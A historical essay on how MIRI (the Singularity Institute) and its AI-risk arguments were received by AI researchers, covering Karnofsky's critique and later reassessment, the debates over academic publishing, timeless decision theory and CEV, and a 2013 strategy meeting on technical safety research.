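Muehlhauser also said that Bostrom's forthcoming book would cover only a small part of what researchers at the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had worked out in conversation, and AI researchers could not have responded to arguments that nobody had written down.

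Yudkowsky replied separately, calling Karnofsky's detailed criticism a "rare gift" and addressing only its main technical objection. Karnofsky had distinguished between AI agents, which act in the world, and AI tools. A tool, like Google Maps, calculates the best course and displays it, and a person decides whether to follow it. He thought tools would be much safer and that the institute had neglected them. This objection was also Karnofsky's best guess at the unspoken argument behind the experts' silence, because friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive.

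Yudkowsky's reply helps test that guess. He pointed out that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to McCarthy, Minsky, Good, Norvig or Vinge. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines. Goertzel, Hall and Hibbard had each written that the institute was silly to pursue Friendly AI when the answer was obviously something else, and each proposed a different answer. Hibbard had also made a narrower complaint in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular kind of neural network.

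The institute's critics evidently shared no single refutation. The majority of researchers, who said nothing, might still have had one, but it would be odd if none of the critics had ever mentioned it.

### When silence counts against a claim

Karnofsky's inference is sound in some fields. Suppose someone claims to have broken a cipher that banks use. Cryptographers will read the claim within hours, because checking it is their job and the first to confirm it will become famous. If none has confirmed it after a month, the claim is probably wrong.

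Experts' silence is much weaker evidence against a claim when few of them have read it, or when those who agree with it would rather not say so. In a hypothetical field with 200 experts, a sound argument persuades half of the experts who study it, and an unsound one persuades none. An observer initially gives an argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound, then looks for public endorsements and finds none. The table shows the chance the observer should give it afterwards.

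| Experts who have studied the argument | If 1 in 5 persuaded experts would speak up | If 1 in 50 would |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Almost 0% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |

If one in five readers is willing to speak up, each reader has a one in ten chance of endorsing a sound argument. With ten readers, the chance that none of them endorses it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. An unsound argument would certainly get no endorsements, so the chance that an argument with no endorsements is sound is 0.35 / (0.35 + 1), or about 26 per cent.

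The institute was closer to the bottom row than the top. It had published nothing in the main AI journals and conferences, and Tallinn's developers were not necessarily aware of the problem. The people who had read its work also had little professional reason to answer. Responding to a broken cipher is part of a cryptographer's job, but most AI researchers could do theirs without an opinion on the institute's argument.

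Endorsing the institute was also probably riskier for an AI researcher than criticizing it, because an endorser could look like a crank, while someone who called it science fiction risked very little. If so, more supporters than critics stayed silent, and the silence was even weaker evidence against the institute. But if many researchers had read the work and found it wrong, there should have been plenty of criticism, since it carried so little risk. Academic AI produced so little that most researchers had probably not read the work or did not care.

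Physicists are right to reject designs for perpetual motion machines unread, because well-tested laws rule out all such machines. AI researchers had no comparable result about what goals an intelligent machine would have. This weakens a possible defense of Karnofsky, that experts don't need to study every argument they reject. The AI field's record of failed predictions was a reason to doubt forecasts about timing, but not claims about a machine's goals.

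The silence was better evidence about the institute's competence than about its argument. The institute aimed, among other things, to make people aware of the risk, but after more than a decade it had persuaded hardly anyone in the field that the risk concerned them. Muehlhauser admitted that it had not tried hard to get endorsements, which makes their absence weaker evidence against the argument but reflects worse on the organisation. A donor could reasonably have taken the danger seriously and still given the money to someone else. Karnofsky gave similar advice, encouraging donors who cared about existential risk to put money aside for other organisations.

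### Karnofsky's reassessment in 2016

GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs in 2011 to consider charities of any kind. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. By 2016 it was supporting work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled first guessing that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and were "simply not bothering to engage". He had assumed that an important topic would probably have its own community of experts, and that the institute's people were not that community.

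He began to doubt this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. According to the Open Philanthropy document, he got the impression that his friends' colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. They did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed his mind most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that aligning machines' values with people's was a problem. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use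 the tool argument. After reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015, he decided that his "earlier guesses about strong latent counterarguments had been falsified".

If researchers were willing to consider much the same argument once Bostrom made it, a secret refutation is unlikely to explain their earlier silence. But Bostrom's book was also better written, Oxford University Press published it, and Selman recalls that machine perception had begun to work in the meantime. The AAAI panel was calm in 2009 because it saw no existing project leading towards self-improving machines, and the progress in perception had weakened that reason by 2015. Karnofsky was looking for a strong counterargument, and he could easily have overlooked a judgement about timing that had gone out of date.

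His evidence also came largely from people who were likely to be interested. He relied on friends' impressions of their colleagues and on reports from a conference about AI safety. He acknowledged that the open letter issued after the conference was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

Karnofsky had also become more willing to trust his own judgement. In 2011 he gave his intuitions little weight because he was not an expert. By 2015 he had changed his mind, partly because he did not find the published criticisms of *Superintelligence* compelling, including those from AI researchers. After four years of study he may have been entitled to judge them. A sceptic could object that he stopped deferring to experts just as some of them, such as Littman, began to explain in public why they disagreed.

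Karnofsky mentioned other influences too. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which made it seem easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He thought the institute had become better run. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, but considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor.

He now believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The subject mixed technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. This view is easier to accept for steps 3 and 4 of the institute's argument, which concern a machine's goals, than for the first two, because AI researchers surely knew more than most people about how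 hard it is to build intelligent machines and how quickly such machines might improve.

Karnofsky wrote that he would in future be less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument was invalid. He would also need less proof before concluding that an idea had failed to catch on because nobody had engaged with it. He remained unwilling to bet on unusual ideas he had not investigated thoroughly, and he said he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable for keeping his old view.

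## The institute's own choices about academic publishing

Karnofsky looked for experts who had judged the institute's arguments and found few, partly because the institute had seldom published those arguments where AI researchers would read them. It was short of people who could write papers, and Yudkowsky, its leading researcher, had little wish to write them.

### Where the ideas took shape

In June 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, wrote that almost all discussion of Friendly AI happened on mailing lists and forums, in email threads and in conversation rather than in papers. The day before, he had discussed it for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked with the institute. He thought they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they all agreed on a lot of background that nobody had written up. Most of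 the institute's papers borrowed heavily from older material on mailing lists or LessWrong.

This was a pleasant way to work for people who already knew the background. Newcomers could learn it by moving in for a while, but a professor with classes to teach was unlikely to do that. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) described how 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects.

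Yudkowsky's work on decision theory is an example of what outsiders missed. It started from Newcomb's problem, which philosophers had debated for decades. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists say you should take both boxes because the money is already in place. Evidential decision theorists say you should take only the closed box because people who do so nearly always get $1 million.

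Yudkowsky believed he had solved the problem, but he said on LessWrong that explaining it properly would take a whole series of posts. He repeated his offer to write it up as a doctoral thesis if a university would let him skip "8 years of class attendance". The LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* said there seemed little hope of his publishing soon, and tried to build an alternative from ideas on the forum. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, then asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing.

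Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. The central idea is to choose as if you were determining the output of an abstract computation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same computation to predict your choice, so you should take one box. He thought the subject needed a "mini-book".

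Yudkowsky's long report *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) claimed that someone following the theory would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that two players following it could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by betraying the other. One LessWrong reader found that the manuscript gave an example in place of the formal presentation it had promised, followed by a note that the text had been cut off and a bibliography with one entry. Another praised the writing but found no formal advance on what forum members already knew.

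This was probably the easiest of the institute's early work to present to academics, because it addressed a recognised problem with an existing literature. Yudkowsky knew that literature well enough to recommend books from it.

### Yudkowsky on peer review

Around the end of 2009, a critic on LessWrong asked whether Yudkowsky had ever built an AI, earned a relevant degree or published a paper in a real mathematics journal. A defender dismissed most of the questions, but agreed that the one about journals was relevant and answered no. Someone else added that unpublished work doesn't count in academic research.

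Yudkowsky replied that such a rule made it hard for him not to "walk out on academia entirely". He had little patience for "dimwit status games", and would have written off a company that treated its own internal journals that way. He was happy for others at the institute to try to publish, but thought those working directly on Friendly AI should have a firm rule against wasting time on it. He said that plenty of smart academics were willing to discuss a blog post, and suggested just dealing with them.

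This policy could reach only academics who had already found the blog. It also made the institute's contacts a poor sample of the field, since they were the academics least bothered by the lack of journal publication.

Several readers objected. One denied that academics had any such rule, and said they needed a self-contained explanation they could follow without doing their own research, which was usually easy to publish once written. Another had posted a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and a personal website, and it had still received more than eighty citations. This reader nonetheless thought Yudkowsky should seek status, because he depended on donors, most of whom knew nothing about decision theory and had only status to go on. Yudkowsky called this fair enough but said his book on rationality came first.

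The most useful criticism came from a reader who grasped the decision theory intuitively but could not check it for flaws. The reader proposed that an author should always give enough detail for others to find a flaw if there is one. Otherwise, someone who gets stuck reconstructing the theory cannot tell whether the mistake is theirs or the author's, and will probably give up. Yudkowsky readily admitted that the theory had a couple of known problems and that he had not yet formalised one part of it. He refused to disguise that gap with Greek letters, because he thought earlier theorists had done so and then failed to notice how much work they had left.

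That was honest of him, but it gave experts almost nothing definite to refute. If a decision theorist had written a critique in 2009, Yudkowsky could have said in good faith that it attacked the wrong version.

He also complained that critics kept changing their demands. He said they first wanted him to invent something, then to publish it in a journal, then to name prominent scholars who supported him, and finally to show that the whole field agreed. He had a point, and Karnofsky did ask for prominent supporters in 2012. But the demands are less arbitrary than this complaint implies, because a scholar is much more likely to support a theory after reading a complete statement of it.

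### Muehlhauser's two posts

Muehlhauser first took up the question of academic publishing in 2011, before he joined the institute's staff. By his own estimate, he had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and he concluded that on the most important issues it was still behind Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He thought this was partly because the institute had no articles in established peer-reviewed journals, which he considered almost unique for a ten-year-old research institute.

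He expected journal articles to impress donors and make the institute look less like a cult. Short, well-referenced answers would also save its people from repeatedly explaining why they could not just program an AI to maximise human happiness. Above all, he thought articles might attract clever people who would help or criticise. He gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in these problems who might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not want to risk time on work that nobody had refereed.

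The post was mostly practical advice, and Muehlhauser used CEV to show how much would need to change for a journal. Yudkowsky had illustrated "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in a sense you want box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a precise vocabulary for this, based on means and ends and on what a person would want if fully informed.

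"Extrapolation" was more confusing, because Yudkowsky used it for two different things. Suppose you choose box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives you box B corrects your mistake about how to get the diamond. An AI that gives you neither box, because you wouldn't care about diamonds if you had grown up differently, changes your underlying goal. Most people would welcome the first and many would object to the second, so a philosopher would want to know which one Yudkowsky was proposing. Muehlhauser admitted that he had tried to read CEV a few times and given up, confused by points like this.

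In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that CEV needed rewriting but doubted the rest of the plan. He suspected that after publishing in a philosophy journal, he would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas, including the philosophers. He had opened one of the papers that Muehlhauser recommended and stopped after a couple of pages. He wrote that the institute's real audience was the general public and "competent AGI researchers". Muehlhauser answered that AGI researchers read journals too, and named *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Yudkowsky also attributed the lack of papers to the fact that only he and Shulman could write them, and he was busy with his book.

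On this account, most of academic AI was never among the intended readers, since few people in it were trying to build general intelligence.

Soon afterwards Muehlhauser changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* he gave four:

- Articles on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have won more attention and done more good than their counterparts in journals.
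- Journal articles cost a lot of time, money and expertise.
- Authors had to get past reviewers' biases and journals' dislike of novelty.
- It was easier to work with established academics who had already cleared these hurdles, and to influence them, as Shulman was doing.

The second and fourth reasons are sensible for an organisation paying four full-time salaries. The first is weaker, because by Muehlhauser's own account the institute had no articles in established journals to compare the essays with. Bostrom's preprints also benefited from his post at Oxford, and attention from the public is not the same as attention from researchers.

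A commenter gave better evidence for publishing on the web. A philosophy student at Rutgers University had just written a dissertation on how to act when unsure about morality, and named three inspirations for it: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. The commenter still favoured publishing in journals. Another commenter thought that peer review improved papers and kept authors honest, because referees can object to inflated claims or a selective review of earlier work. Readers who know the subject can spot these faults themselves, but most of the researchers the institute had failed to reach did not know it.

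By 2012 Muehlhauser agreed with neither post. Both posts were about whether to publish in philosophy and cognitive science journals, and in the first he said he was not familiar with publishing in computer science. Even if the institute had fully followed his original advice, an AI researcher who kept up with the main machine-learning conferences would probably not have noticed a difference.

### The argument of June 2012

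The debate resumed a year later, after the institute had published several new papers. Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, welcomed them but argued that academic papers are a terrible place to discuss Friendly AI. Vance acknowledged that there might be other reasons to write them.

Her first complaint was that academic publishing was too slow for ideas that build on one another. An author who posts an essay on a blog can read comments within hours and reply the next day, while a paper takes months to write and months more to appear. Even a long formal document could be published faster outside journals. Yudkowsky had answered Karnofsky's critique of the institute in about three weeks.

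She also thought papers reached very few people. Journals commonly charged outsiders $30 or more per article. Publishers printed only a few hundred copies of most academic books, and a typical LessWrong post got more views than that. A commenter objected that university libraries buy those copies and many people may read each one.

Vance's other main worry was conformity. She argued that universities weed out people who leave the standard track long before they reach tenure, so an idea as odd as the singularity would struggle there. She also argued that referees rejected good papers and missed obvious errors, and that in most journals they could see who the author was, which favoured people from famous universities. The institute's ideas had not come from academia, and among its directors and staff only Salamon had an academic background. She had left her doctoral programme to join.

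Muehlhauser accepted a good deal of this. Nobody was waiting for papers in order to make progress on Friendly AI, he said, because papers were not for that. When he listed the institute's reasons for writing them, he did not even think of including original research. He gave these instead:

- Many clever people are very busy and use peer review to decide what to read. Famous scientists receive a few supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month.
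- The institute's staff could not talk personally to everyone who took an interest, and blog posts were often too ambiguous to do the job for them.
- Papers brought some credibility with particular people whom the institute wanted to reach.
- They showed that the institute could do serious research. Telling people that Yudkowsky had done some work that he could never reveal did not.
- The format forced its authors to write clearly and connect their claims to existing research. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's written debate with Hanson, in which readers could find five interpretations of every other paragraph and no references to check.

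Vance asked who had joined the cause because of a paper. Muehlhauser said that he was still collecting data and lacked permission to share most of it, but he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, whom Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" had brought to the cause. Neither was an AI researcher, and the paper was not the institute's. These examples support the claim that papers can persuade people, but they provide little evidence about whether the institute's own papers would have persuaded AI researchers.

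Vance doubted that peer review was the real obstacle. She thought that people who rejected the institute's work because it had not been peer reviewed would probably find another reason if it were. She had also just talked to a graduate student whose paper had taken hundreds of hours of extra work over a year to get published. Muehlhauser replied that the student's career depended on pleasing particular journals, but the careers of the institute's staff did not. He said they would send a paper elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that did not improve it.

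That freedom limited the institute's readership, because the journals that are hardest to get into are often the ones the field reads. Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom had written a paper for *Communications of the ACM*, which goes to a very large number of computer scientists. He thought the magazine might reject it because it was too philosophical and they had no space to answer all the common objections. Publication there would have been the institute's best chance so far to reach ordinary AI researchers.

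Several commenters with academic experience thought that both sides had misunderstood the role of papers. Researchers normally talk to colleagues first and circulate a draft, then put it online and submit it to a journal at about the same time. The published version gives everybody the same text to argue about. Private discussion and journal publication are stages of one process, and the institute had mostly stopped after the first stage.

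### Two papers on a busy academic's desk

To make his case, Muehlhauser asked Vance which text a busy academic would be more likely to read and take seriously after receiving *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" from another. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote the second, which appeared as a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* under a slightly different title.

| | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (2012) |
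|---|---|---|
| Length | A book, with its own glossary | One chapter |
| References | Few | Many, to philosophy, psychology and neuroscience |
| Terminology | Largely the author's own, such as "causal validity semantics" | Mostly that of moral philosophy, such as "ideal preference" theories of value |
| Venue | The institute's website | An edited volume from Springer |

In ten minutes with the chapter, an academic could read the abstract, learn that it aimed to show how hard it is to specify human values, and check the references for work she knew. If she objected to ideal preference theories, she could turn straight to the passage recommending them. After ten minutes with *Creating Friendly AI*, she would still be learning the vocabulary. She could not easily tell whether an unfamiliar term stood for a new idea or an old one under a new name. Muehlhauser had shown that terms in CEV sometimes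 stood for old ideas.

Muehlhauser said that CEV contained no citations, although it covered ground philosophers had discussed for centuries. He thought the chapter looked much less "crankish", even though neither author had a post at an elite university. Yudkowsky found it very hard to write with full references, and his papers still read like long blog posts. A commenter suggested that learning to do so would be good for him and might stop him from reinventing other people's work. Someone else replied that Muehlhauser and his remote research assistants were already taking care of that.

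Still, the comparison is a little unfair to the older document, because Yudkowsky was trying to describe how a benevolent machine would work, whereas the chapter argues for a conclusion about human values and surveys the evidence. The institute had learned to write for academics, but at first it wrote mainly for philosophers, who would probably prefer the chapter. AI researchers might have found more to engage with in a proposed design, if Yudkowsky had written it up in thirty pages using their field's terms.

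### The turn to mathematics

A LessWrong reader wrote in the 2012 discussion that mathematical results were the only way to make real progress towards provably friendly AI. The institute soon moved in that direction. It held a research workshop in November 2012, and in early 2013 Muehlhauser shifted its focus from strategy (broad questions about how advanced AI might arrive and what to do about it) to technical research.

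Muehlhauser explained why in October 2013, in a meeting with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Muehlhauser thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic questions would only become clear to people who tried to solve the technical ones. Other organisations had taken over rationality training and community-building, which had kept the institute busy for most of its history. He also said that technical problems attracted cleverer people, and that technical research got much greater "traction with academia" than strategic research.

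Christiano's project shows what the institute could now offer. A machine that rewrites itself has to judge its own reasoning, and logic limits how far it can do so. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, since one could then use it to write "this sentence is false". Christiano replaced truth with probability. In his system, for any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*,

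if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

For example, if the system gives a sentence a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7. It can specify its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly, and that small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. A logician could check the proof without having an opinion about intelligence explosions.

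Christiano had developed the work since the November workshop. By the time of the meeting, he had given a talk on it at Harvard and was preparing a version for a journal. The institute's staff were looking for other technical people who might come to workshops, which was more systematic than its earlier approaches. In 2011, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of Karnofsky's interview, Yudkowsky planned to attend that year's AGI conference, hoping to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team.

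The change did not immediately produce more refereed papers, and most of the institute's output in 2013 was still reports and drafts. Yudkowsky also still considered informal outlets, telling the meeting that he urgently had to write up a list of unsolved problems and that the first draft might go on Facebook.

He wasn't trying to win over the field either. He had never had much hope of giving an AGI project results thirty years later that would make its machine safe, because he thought its builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. The institute was gathering a community more to do research than to influence other people. Muehlhauser cared more about academia, but he also had several other reasons for choosing technical work.

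There is only modest evidence that academic AI researchers responded to any of this before 2014, and the clearest response came from the other people in the room. Muehlhauser's remark about traction was his own impression, and he was comparing two kinds of work by the same small organisation. An invitation to speak at Harvard shows interest, but in a piece of mathematical logic.

Steinhardt disagreed that AI researchers generally recognised reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a machine's development they could add it, whereas Yudkowsky saw adding it early as a requirement.

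Amodei asked about a visual system as good as the human one, which Google might plausibly build with neural networks within 10 or 20 years. Nobody would understand exactly how it worked, but he doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained such a part. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with a well-understood learning algorithm that only formed beliefs about the world, but he became nervous when a learned component could decide how the system modified itself.

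Steinhardt then suggested that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that he trusted them to guarantee exactly what they covered. If a thousand random draws from a barrel have gone well, the next draw from it will very probably go well too. But a machine that has become superintelligent is in circumstances that nobody could test beforehand, so its next action is not another draw from that barrel. Steinhardt thought that a system that repeated whatever had worked before, without checking its own robustness, would not function well enough to be a threat.

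These were substantive answers from people who knew machine learning and identified the assumptions they rejected. The institute posted its summary of the meeting in January 2014.
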